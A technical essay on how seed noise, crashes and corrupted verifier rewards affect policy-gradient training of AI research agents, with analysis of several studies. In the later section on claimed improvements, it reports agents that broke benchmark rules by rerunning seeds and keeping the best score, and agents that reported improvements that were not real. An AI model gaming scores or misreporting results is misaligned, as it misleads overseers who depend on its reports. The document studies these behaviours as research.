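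*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves the same order of regret for ordinary step-by-step training. The learning rate must be at most of order Δmin²/(Δmax log(nk)), where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps to the best choice. If all worse choices are equally bad, this condition becomes roughly linear in the gap, which agrees better with Baudry and colleagues' results. Lattimore doubts that the square on Δmin can be removed in general, though his lower bound applies only to the continuous version.

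The first of these conditions would make learning very slow in the running example. With 1,000 experiments and true effects that all lie within one σ of each other, the learning rate would have to be below 0.001. At that rate, even if only A and B were left, the policy's probability of choosing A would rise only from 50% to about 54% in 1,000 experiments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger learning rate may work well on many problems. But no theorem yet covers a rate that is both safe for many choices and fast enough for a practical number of experiments.

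A research agent whose experiments still crash often is in a situation close to Lattimore's hard case, because the rewards for working ideas differ far less from each other than from the reward for a crash. The agent may therefore settle on a few working ideas while it learns to avoid crashes, before it has learned which working ideas are better. The luck would come mainly from which ideas it samples, because seed noise is tiny compared with the effect of a crash.

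### Does luck correct itself?

Seed noise favors no choice in particular, so ordinary runs should follow B's lucky one, and the policy should return to A. This is largely true for two choices and a small learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1 in the running example, the continuous version of the regret bound limits the total loss from detours to about 11 points, however long training continues.

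The objection does not account for an asymmetry in what the policy observes. If luck favors A, the better choice, the policy loses nothing. If luck favors B, the agent runs A less often, and ordinary results for B do little to correct the mistake because the baseline has moved to B's level. Only new runs of A can show that A is better. When A has a probability of 1%, a GRPO group of 128 has a 28% chance of containing no run of A, in which case it provides no information about the gap between A and B. At 0.1%, that chance rises to 88%.

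Noise can also help a policy that is already stuck, as Garg and colleagues argued in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021). If rewards are exact and the baseline equals B's reward, a run of B doesn't move the policy. With noisy rewards, every run of B moves it a little, sometimes toward A, but under the ordinary gradient these movements are tiny. When B has a probability of 99%, a typical run of B changes the log-odds by 0.02η, while a run of A changes them by about 2η. The paper's estimator removes the factor that shrinks the updates, so noise can push the policy away from B more quickly.

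This benefit matters most when something other than noise caused the problem, such as a bad starting policy or a change in the task. Noise can equally push a policy deeper into a mistake. In the two-choice example, the expected length of the remaining detour shrinks from one experiment to the next only if the learning rate is below Δ. Above Δ, the policies that get worse raise the expected length by more than the policies that recover lower it.

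### What changes in language-model training

The theorems describe a policy with a separate number for each choice, one experiment per update and unlimited time. A research agent based on a language model differs from this policy in several ways, some of which make early commitment less likely.

Large batches are the main protection against reinforcing lucky results. If 128 results contribute equally to one update at a learning rate of 1, a single lucky run of B raises the probability of choosing B from 50% to only 50.4%. For a policy that chooses between A and B, one update from 128 experiments has roughly the same effect as 128 separate updates at a 128th of the learning rate. The protection weakens if researchers raise the learning rate to make faster progress per batch. It is also weaker for an agent with thousands of possible proposals, because most proposals appear at most once in a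 batch, with no repeat runs to average out a lucky result.

Large batches also limit the number of updates. Each update of the nanoGPT agent takes more than 400 GPU-hours, so 100 updates would take over 40,000 GPU-hours and produce 12,800 experiments. That is far too few to rely on a guarantee about the long run. A policy that settles on a mediocre idea in the first 20 updates may keep choosing it until the compute runs out.

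GRPO caps changes in probability, a method called clipping, which limits sudden jumps but can also slow recovery. Suppose the cap lets a choice's probability rise by at most 20% of its current value per batch. B can go from 50% to 99% in four batches, but A needs 22 to return from 1% to 50%, even if every batch favors it. In practice, the cap applies to each token of a proposal and takes effect only when the algorithm uses the same batch for several steps, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

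Adam may remove a safeguard that the convergence proofs depend on. Softmax policies avoid permanent commitment because their updates shrink near certainty, but Adam partly undoes this shrinking by dividing by a running average of gradient sizes. Mei and colleagues proved that a simpler method, which divides the whole gradient by its length, has an infinite committal rate and can fail permanently, like the natural policy gradient. Their proof does not cover Adam, which uses a slowly changing average and updates weights that affect many choices at once. Larger updates could also help a stuck policy escape, as in Garg and colleagues' method. GRPO's division is less of a concern because it rescales the rewards and leaves the shrinking factor in place.

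Shared weights probably make the largest difference, and they could help or hurt. A lucky run also raises the probability of similar proposals, so the agent can commit to a family of ideas instead of a single one. But the agent can also learn about a neglected idea from related ones that it still tries, which a policy with a separate number for each idea cannot do. *Small steps no more* leaves the extension to models with shared weights for future work.

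Near-ties are also common among research ideas, although both convergence proofs assume there are no exact ties. Mei and colleagues show that when two ideas are equally good, the expected update favors whichever is already more likely until it dominates. The agent loses no reward, but it stops testing the other idea. If a later change to the recipe makes the abandoned idea better, the agent may no longer propose that idea often enough to find out.

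## What happened when research agents were trained or guided by experiment results

Si and colleagues trained a language model on the results of its own experiments. Its average proposal clearly improved, but the best proposal in each batch did not, and by the end almost every proposal for nanoGPT was one of two simple changes. This looks like early commitment, but crashes alone could have caused it. The researchers did not report measuring seed noise, so their experiment can't show how much luck contributed.

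### A better average but no better maximum

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, with standard GRPO. Besides the nanoGPT problem, they gave it a post-training problem, which was to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The reward was the smaller model's accuracy on a validation set. As in the nanoGPT problem, a failed run received a reward of 0.

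| | Post-training | Pre-training (nanoGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per update | 256 | 128 |
| Rounds of training | 40 | 68 |
| Reward of the unmodified program | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Highest reward in each batch | no clear trend | no clear trend |

The average rewards stay below the unmodified program's reward largely because they include the failed runs. Si and colleagues consider the maximum reward more important because one breakthrough is worth more to research than many safe ideas.

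In the first nanoGPT batch, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, or evaluated a running average of the model's weights. After 68 rounds, 119 of the 128 ideas made one of these two changes. In both problems, the reasoning the model wrote before each idea also became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length.

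### Why simple ideas took over

To explain the shorter reasoning, Si and colleagues sorted the ideas from the first 20 rounds by reasoning length. The 30% with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. They hypothesize that longer reasoning produces more complex ideas, which the coding model more often fails to implement. Since failures receive no reward, training then favors short reasoning and simple ideas.

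This evidence is a correlation, but another of their tests supports the same conclusion. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote the code for its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. Whether an idea earns a reward therefore depends heavily on how well it suits the coding model, regardless of its scientific merit.

Fewer crashes could explain the whole increase in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. If every nanoGPT idea that ran had only matched the unmodified recipe, those averages would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. If every working idea in the last round had instead been as good as the best of Claude Opus 4.5's 50 ideas, that would have added only about 0.0014 to the average, because a crash lowers the reward 180 times as much as that best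 idea raises it.

The assumption is too simple, because some ideas run but make the loss worse. When GPT-5 proposed ideas in a separate search, its changes to settings had an average loss of 3.25, about the same as the unmodified recipe, while its changes to the algorithm averaged 3.89. Part of the increase in Qwen's average reward may come from avoiding harmful changes. But GPT-5's best result, a loss of 3.17, also came from a change to the algorithm, so an agent that avoids all such changes also gives up its best ideas.

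The same arithmetic shows how training can discard a very good idea even without seed noise. Suppose a simple change has no effect on the loss and runs 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.292. An ambitious change reaches a loss of 3.141, the lowest Si and colleagues report from any search, but runs only 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.191. It would have to run 92% of the time to match the simple change. Policy gradient training raises the average reward, so it would favor the simple change even if the gradient were exact.

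In the post-training problem, the crash signal was less dominant. A failure lowered the reward by 0.48, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet raised it by 0.124, a ratio of about 4 rather than 180. The highest reward still did not rise, so an extreme ratio cannot be the only explanation. Qwen3-30B may have produced fewer good ideas to reinforce. The best of 50 ideas from the larger Qwen3-235B raised the reward by only 0.022, a ratio of about 22.

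### Whether seed noise contributed

Si and colleagues don't mention rerunning any idea with a new seed in their description of the reinforcement learning, so the true σ of both problems is unknown. Crashes and the focus on average reward are enough to produce the collapse onto two ideas, so the collapse is not evidence of seed noise. Noise could still have contributed, because lucky scores for the two ideas could have strengthened their lead once they had become common.

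The last nanoGPT batch has 119 runs of only two basic ideas, so the variation among runs of the same idea would give an upper estimate of seed noise. The estimate is an upper one because the variation also includes differences in how the coding model wrote each version. Si and colleagues have published execution records from their project, so other researchers may be able to make this estimate.

The post-training reward also favors recipes whose accuracy fluctuates, because it is the highest accuracy the small model reaches at any point during training. If the program measures accuracy ten times and the measurements vary independently around the same level, a standard deviation of 1 point adds 1.5 points to the reward on average, and a standard deviation of 3 points adds 4.6. Neighboring checkpoints are usually similar, so the actual advantage is probably smaller.

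Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem and stopped all of them early, because none brought a clear gain:

- They added ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt.
- They added a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. The model's reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise.
- They subtracted a penalty for ideas that shared many words with earlier ones. The ideas stayed diverse and the reward tended to rise, but not markedly faster than without the penalty.

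The third result suggests that preventing the collapse is not enough to make an agent find better ideas, though the trial may have been too short for a slow benefit to appear.

### What each update used

If all 128 nanoGPT ideas run to the end, one update takes 128 × 8 × 25/60 = 427 GPU-hours. Ideas that crash early use less. The 8,704 experiments over 68 rounds therefore took at most about 29,000 GPU-hours. For the post-training problem, one update takes up to 256 GPU-hours for each hour of training the recipe is allowed.

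Running every idea twice would have doubled these figures or halved the number of ideas in each batch. Yang and colleagues trained an agent on Kaggle competitions, using eight GPUs for one to three days per competition. A complete training run therefore took 192 to 576 GPU-hours, compared with 427 for a single nanoGPT update. This made it practical for them to repeat the whole training, which Si and colleagues do not report doing.

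### Agents that did improve on Kaggle tasks

Yang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 12 competitions from MLE-Bench, a collection of 75 Kaggle tasks, with three runs per competition. The table shows five of the 12 tasks, with standard errors over three runs. It compares the best of the trained model's last 128 programs with the untrained model's result in AIDE, a program that prompts a model repeatedly and organizes its solutions in a tree.

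| Task | Untrained model with AIDE | Trained model | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay scoring (higher is better) | 0.331 ± 0.018 | 0.746 ± 0.002 | 23 |
| Pizza requests (higher is better) | 0.589 ± 0.004 | 0.663 ± 0.011 | 6 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 (higher is better) | 0.827 ± 0.044 | 0.951 ± 0.000 | 3 |
| Leaf classification (lower is better) | 0.884 ± 0.016 | 0.124 ± 0.000 | 48 |
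| Author identification (lower is better) | 0.596 ± 0.053 | 0.404 ± 0.011 | 4 |

These improvements are large compared with the variation between runs. The small trained model also beat the much larger models in the comparison on eight of the 12 tasks. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Yang and colleagues add the condition that the small model needs enough compute.

Crashes dominated the reward signal about as much here as in nanoGPT. In the pizza task, where the goal is to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, training raised the score by 0.074. A program that failed completely got −10, so failing lowered the score by about 140 times as much as training raised it. The agent's best programs still improved, so a large crash penalty doesn't always prevent an agent from learning which working ideas are better. Partial credit probably helped it past the early failures. Without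 that credit, one training run on a plant-disease task never produced a valid solution.

The standard errors measure variation between complete training runs of the agent, not σ for the individual programs. Each improvement also combines the effects of everything the agent learned, whereas a single research choice may have a much smaller effect. So we can't use these results to determine the effect-to-noise ratio that the agent faced during training.

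In the same study, training with prompts that asked the agent to improve an earlier solution helped on 10 of the 12 tasks, but the gain was only 0.001 on the tabular data and 0.003 on a task about the sentiment of tweets. On leaf classification, the loss was 0.469 ± 0.244 without these prompts and 0.124 with them. A standard error of 0.244 over three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42, so the three agents trained without the prompts must have reached very different losses. Three runs are too few to show whether any of these agents had committed early to a poor solution.

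The Kaggle agents also drifted toward simple solutions, partly because of speed. Yang and colleagues' system updates the model when enough programs have finished, without waiting for the slow ones. In a training period of length T, it collects about

n(a) ≈ π(a) · T / Δt(a)

results for choice *a*, where Δt(a) is the running time. In the pizza task, the agent settled on a logistic regression that scored 0.64 in less than a second. A more elaborate program scored 0.66 in 115 seconds. If the policy proposes both equally often, the fast one contributes more than 100 times as many results to the updates.

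Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each update by the program's running time, which cancels Δt in the formula. The agent then explored slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, although its average running time still tended to fall. The bias toward fast programs cannot explain the collapse in nanoGPT, where every successful run lasted the same 25 minutes.

### When speed is part of the reward

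A later study treats speed as part of the goal. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time. They replaced the reward r of a program that ran for δ seconds with

r − ρ̂ · δ

where ρ̂ is an estimate of the reward that a good policy earns per second. A slow program must therefore earn more to be worthwhile. A program that crashes at once would do well under this rule, because it uses almost no time, so Tian and Yang charge each failure for the full time limit and subtract another 10.

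They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on 22 MLE-Bench tasks, running each method three times per task. At the end of the time budget, their method scored 19.2% better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. The three runs again repeat the agent's training, and the paper's figures do not separate out the seed noise of individual programs.

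Parts of their reward could make such noise matter more. A program that beats every stored solution earns an extra 0.5, on tasks where valid scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. It gets the whole bonus even if a lucky seed puts it ahead by only 0.001. The system also ranks up to 1,280 stored programs and starts the next round from the best 128, which favors lucky scores, as the previous section explains.

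Tian and Yang also trained an agent on the nanoGPT speedrun. With 64 experiments per batch and a limit of 25 minutes on eight GPUs, one update takes up to 213 GPU-hours. For a script that reaches a loss of L, the reward before the charge for time is

- 10 − L if L is above the target of 3.28
- 10 − L + 5 + 100 · (3.28 − L) if L is at or below the target, with the last term limited to 3
- −10 if the script fails

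Crossing the target adds 5 points, and a script that crashes scores about 17 points lower than one just above the target. The crash penalty is only 3.3 times the bonus, so a small improvement near the target can visibly change the reward.

The bonus also magnifies seed noise. A script with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would get it in about half of its runs. Suppose the noise is 0.005, the rough figure from the parameter-golf rules, and two scripts have true losses of 3.2775 and 3.2825. The gap in loss equals the noise, so the effect-to-noise ratio is 1. Applying the reward formula lowers this ratio to about 0.9, assuming normally distributed noise. Near the target, the formula therefore makes the quality signal far larger compared with crashes and loses little information about which script is better.

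At the final time budget, the agent trained with the new method beat the target loss by a margin 85.7% larger than the ordinary agent's. The difference in loss was probably smaller than this percentage suggests. If the better agent had reached 3.25, the lowest loss that the reward credits, the other would have been at 3.264, a difference of 0.014. The two agents also had different reward formulas, so penalizing time use may not be the only reason for the difference. Tian and Yang do not report the number of repetitions alongside this result.

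### Learning from results without changing the weights

An agent can also use experiment results by reading them before it proposes the next idea. Si and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary search. In each of ten rounds, the model received earlier ideas with their scores. It combined and varied the ideas that had beaten the baseline, and also proposed new ones unlike those already tried. The share of new ideas fell as the search went on.

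On nanoGPT, Claude-4.5-Opus lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141 with about 800 ideas, less than a tenth as many as in the reinforcement learning run. Si and colleagues then reran the best recipe under the speedrun's rules, and it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. This second run makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Human contestants had reached 2.1 minutes by then, which shows that far better ideas existed.

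On the post-training problem, Claude-4.5-Sonnet raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. It found early that a plain policy gradient worked better than GRPO in this setup and used that finding in all later rounds. Many different ideas therefore included this change, which gave the change something close to repeated tests, although the paper mentions no exact reruns.

The search succeeded where reinforcement learning had not, but this is not a fair comparison of the two methods because the search used far more capable models than Qwen3-30B. Of these models, Opus kept improving over more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped. The results do show that the execution system could identify good ideas and that large improvements on the problems were still possible.

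### How often agents' claimed improvements were real

An agent that reads its own results can be misled by them in much the same way as an agent trained on them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 finished runs by AI agents on 12 tasks. The logs recorded the actual results of individual experiments for two of the benchmarks, Prime Intellect's nanoGPT speedrun and Chip-Bench, in which agents improve a hardware design.

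A language model identified what the agent had concluded from each experiment. Shi and colleagues counted an improvement as real if the logged result beat the best earlier result in that run. They also checked whether a later experiment modified or extended that one.

| The agent's conclusion | Speedrun: real improvement | Chip-Bench: real improvement | Speedrun: built on later | Chip-Bench: built on later |
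|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the speedrun, an experiment was far more likely to have produced a real improvement when the agents claimed one than when they reported a failure. But the agents built on 91% of the claimed improvements, including most of the false ones, so 194 of 324 follow-up experiments extended an improvement that was not real. On Chip-Bench, a real improvement was no more likely when the agents claimed one than when they said nothing.

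Shi and colleagues attribute the speedrun figure to noise, because rerunning one configuration changes the loss by more than most changes to the configuration do (an effect-to-noise ratio below one). This is plausible for a recipe that contestants have already improved many times, but the figure could have other causes.

An experiment counts as a real improvement only if it beats the best result of the run, so an agent's correct claim to have improved on the version it modified can be counted as false. If the claim and the log were based on the same score and the same point of comparison, they would agree however noisy the score was. For noise to produce a false claim, the agent must have compared the result with something else, such as an earlier version that had an unlucky run.

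New records also become rarer as a run gets longer, even without noise. If all results come from the same distribution in random order, the kth experiment has a 1/k chance of beating all earlier ones. A run of 50 experiments then sets 4.5 records on average, or 9%, while in a run of 15 the share is 22%. Runs in the speedrun and Chip-Bench were about this long on average, if the speedrun's 310 logged experiments were spread evenly over the six runs that recorded them and Chip-Bench's 150 over ten. The share of real improvements is therefore low partly because only a new record counts as an improvement.

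Noise also affects the standard for judging improvements. If the previous best score was lucky, a truly better recipe can count as a false improvement, and a lucky new score may count as a real one. Shi and colleagues describe no reruns that would correct either error, so 16% is not the share of claimed improvements with a positive true effect. They do not attribute the Chip-Bench figure to noise. On that benchmark, the agents could not see the official grader, and their own measurements may have differed from it.

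Some agents deliberately exploited seed noise. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents fine-tune a small language model, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, but in three of their four recorded violations they reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. An agent trained on experiment results could learn to do the same if its reward is the best score it can produce.

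The most successful runs in the study kept trying new ideas. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but contributed only 10% of the total gain. By contrast, 93% of Qwen3-30B's proposals at the end of its nanoGPT training were for two ideas. Part of the link between new ideas and success may exist because better models both try more new ideas and score higher. When the same model ran the same task twice, the higher-scoring run tested more new ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

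### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies trained the same agent on the same task at several levels of seed noise. Si and colleagues' agent and the Kaggle agents differed in model, task, training algorithm and crash penalty, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of noise. A direct test would keep all of these fixed and change only σ. Researchers could lower σ by averaging several reruns of each idea, or raise it by adding random numbers to the scores.

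Kaggle tasks would suit such a test because their experiments take little compute. In Tian and Yang's setup, each program gets two processor cores and usually at most ten minutes. With a ten-minute limit, running a batch of 128 programs takes at most about 43 core-hours and no GPU time. Starting with an agent whose programs almost always run would keep crashes from hiding the effect of the noise. Researchers would then have to rerun the final proposals with fresh seeds, since the training scores would overstate the noisier agents' performance.

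## Fresh noise, fixed errors and what training under noisy rewards has shown

The closest existing evidence on noisy research rewards comes from several groups that trained language models on mathematics and programming problems while deliberately corrupting the rewards. Some concluded that training tolerates a lot of noise, others that noise is destructive. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of error. Fresh noise takes a new value in every run, so it averages out. A fixed error takes the same value whenever the agent repeats a choice, so further runs never reduce it. The reward then has three parts:

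R = μ(a) + f(a) + ε

As the number of runs grows, the average reward for choice *a* approaches μ(a) + f(a), where f(a) is the fixed error. Sources of fixed error include a wrong answer key, the same small validation set used to score every experiment, and a random seed that never changes.

### What a reused seed does to two choices

Suppose a training script always sets the seed to 42. Research choice A truly improves the score by 0.5 points and B has no effect, but this seed happens to lower A's score by 0.9 points and raise B's by 0.6. A then scores −0.4 and B scores +0.6 in every run. The policy gradient works as intended, but it favors B because the reward consistently ranks B above A.

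With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy reaches a 90% probability of B after about 100 experiments and 99% after about 800. With a new seed for each run, the chance that the probability of B ever reaches 90% is below 0.1%.

If the seed affects A and B independently, 41% of seeds favor B, which is the same error rate as for a single run of each choice. Running each choice 49 times with seed 42 leaves the error rate at 41%, while using a fresh seed for each run lowers it to 5%.

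Rerunning experiments with the same seed also makes scores look more reliable than they are. The first and second scores would correlate perfectly with each other, but their correlation with the true effects would be only √0.10 = 0.32. In the running example, with 100 proposals, unlimited training under one seed leads to the proposal that scores highest under that seed, whose true effect is 0.40 points above average. Unlimited training with fresh seeds leads to the proposal with the largest true effect, 1.25 points above average.

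Even a small fixed share of the noise limits how much repetition can help. The table splits the running example's noise variance into fixed and fresh parts and gives the chance of picking the worse choice.

| Fixed share of the variance | 1 run of each | 49 runs of each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% | 41% | 12% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
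| 100% | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Reusing a seed may fix only part of the noise. GPUs can produce different results from the same seed, and a change to the code can alter how a program uses its random numbers. Some of the noise may also be common to both choices. If seed 42 produces a favorable order of training data for both A and B, both scores rise and the comparison is unaffected. If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5, the error rate falls from 41% to 37%.

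Learning from many different recipes further protects an agent from seed noise. Suppose 49 recipes include weight averaging, 49 others do not, and all of them use seed 42. If the seed's effect differs from recipe to recipe, it averages out across the recipes, but it would not average out across repeats of one recipe. Any effect the seed has on all the weight-averaging recipes alike would remain.

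Drawing a new seed for each experiment turns this fixed error into fresh noise without extra compute. The error from reusing a validation set remains, and only new questions would reduce it.

### How pass/fail errors change the reward

The experiments with corrupted rewards use a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests, and then returns 1 or 0. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. The net quality of the verifier is

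J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. The average reward is J higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so J replaces the gap Δ when rewards are pass or fail.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how J affects GRPO. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, *s* the standard deviation of the observed rewards and η the learning rate, then *p* changes over time as

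dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

For positive J, *p* falls until the model is always right. At J = 0, *p* has no tendency to move, and for negative J the model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not the final result. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards.

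The 1/J estimate of the slowdown fits a model that is right about half the time. Near the end of training, the paper's formulas give a larger slowdown, because false negatives keep the rewards varying even when almost every answer is right. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7 and 1/J is about 1.4. But reducing wrong answers to 1% takes about 3 times as long as with perfect rewards, and reducing them to 0.1% takes about 9 times as long.

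The equation also assumes extremely large groups of answers. Rad and colleagues note that a finite group adds random movement, which shrinks with the square root of the group size. The equation leaves this out, so it is of little use for predicting how often a policy trained on few samples will commit to a wrong choice.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs at several values of J. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of error also mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the experiment's results for J = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

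### How much fresh noise language models tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, they set a probability *p* of reversing every test result for a whole group of answers, and redrew this noise each time a problem came up. With this noise, J is 1 − 2p.

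With clean rewards, the model scored 89.0% on validation problems late in training. Noise rates up to 20% lowered this score by less than 1 point, 30% noise lowered it by 2 points, and 40% lowered it substantially. Plesner and colleagues caution that the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these results do not establish a safe level of noise.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of corruption because it changes the sign of every advantage but preserves their relative sizes. The average update therefore still points the right way whenever *p* is below one half. Seed noise affects each experiment separately, which is closer to another of the study's conditions, where the results of individual programs were reversed. At a noise rate of 10%, the best validation score was 89.1% with whole-group noise and 86.4% with individual noise, compared with 90.0%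 for clean rewards. The figure for individual noise comes from only two training runs.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so it can produce a full-sized update from a group with no real differences. This helps to explain why individual errors do more damage than errors that reverse a whole group. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. Clean rewards are equal and produce no update, and the same is true if the verifier wrongly rejects all eight. But if it wrongly rejects only one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

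In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) also reversed rewards individually, at rates of up to 40% for false positives and 50% for false negatives. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, mostly with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The table combines their uncorrected results with those of the other two groups.

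| J | Study | Model and task | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| 0.7 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.4 | Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.3 | Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8% | 14.6–16.0% |
| 0.3 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% |
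| 0.3 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| 0.1 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| 0.1 | El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 35.0% |

At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27 on the same task, so J alone predicts the loss poorly. Both models in the table that trained at J = 0.1 lost more than 25 points. The tables in *Noise-corrected GRPO* omit the models' scores before training, so they do not show whether the models learned anything at J = 0.1.

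Gupta and Joshi attribute part of these losses to the training setup, which had a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the original model and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

### What the corrections can and cannot do

If the error rates are known, a training algorithm can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two corrections with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Their backward correction replaces each reward R with

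(R − false-positive rate) / J

At these rates, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. On average, a right answer then earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, as with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient direction of a passing answer by 0.2 and that of a failing answer by −0.8. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. Cai and colleagues report that both methods nearly matched the results of clean training, and that the forward correction was more stable under heavier noise.

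Neither correction can recover information that the verifier has lost. Once the algorithm subtracts the group's average, the backward correction only divides every advantage by J, which enlarges the signal and the noise equally. Standard GRPO would cancel this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues omit that step. The forward weights are the original rewards minus 0.8, so the 0.8 acts as a fixed, high baseline. This may contribute to the forward correction's stability, since Chung and colleagues found that high baselines make early commitment less likely.

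Dividing by J can still help, because it restores the balance between the weakened reward signal and the penalty for drifting from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, a policy trained on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than one trained on clean rewards, no matter how long training lasts. The "rate, not fate" result therefore holds only without the penalty. At J = 0.1, their correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 48.4% to 56.3%, still 18 points below the result with clean rewards.

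The gains were smaller with actual verifiers. Cai and colleagues started with a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unusual format. A small language model rechecked some of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. Adding the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, depending on the model. Using a language model as the only judge gave worse results than the checker for all four models, and the Llama model fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

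### When the same error returns

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 45% of right answers in some formats and only 5% in others. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on these rewards lowered its average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised the score to 31.2% and 31.9%.

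The individual errors were technically fixed, because the program calculated each one from the solution's text. But a model rarely writes a long solution twice in exactly the same words, so these errors would act much like fresh noise. Only the difference between formats recurred reliably. The corrected runs also omitted GRPO's usual normalization, which may explain some of their advantage.

Wrong answer keys are a clearer case of fixed error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose keys contained the model's own earlier mistakes. Each wrong key stayed the same throughout training, so the model received a reward whenever it repeated the mistake.

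Shao and colleagues had reported that training on entirely wrong answer keys came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang began by checking that study's data with language models and by hand, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to match an equivalent form of the answer.

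After these examples were removed, training on wrong keys alone gave an accuracy 9.0 points lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than training on correct keys. The average drop across several benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. The model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Using random numbers as keys was worse still, and left the model less accurate than it was before training.

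These errors also occur without deliberate corruption. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The corrections fail here because they divide by the average J, although J differs between problems when some keys are wrong. If a fifth of all rewards flip at random, J is 0.6 on every problem and training improves the model on all of them. If a fifth of the keys are wrong, J is 1 on most problems but zero or negative on the rest, where the verifier always rejects the right answer and may accept a wrong one. The average J is still close to 0.8, and dividing by it does not reverse the sign on the problems with wrong keys. In Zhu and Kang's tests with 50% wrong keys, several corrections and improved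 training algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, and all remained more than 3 points below clean training on MATH-500.

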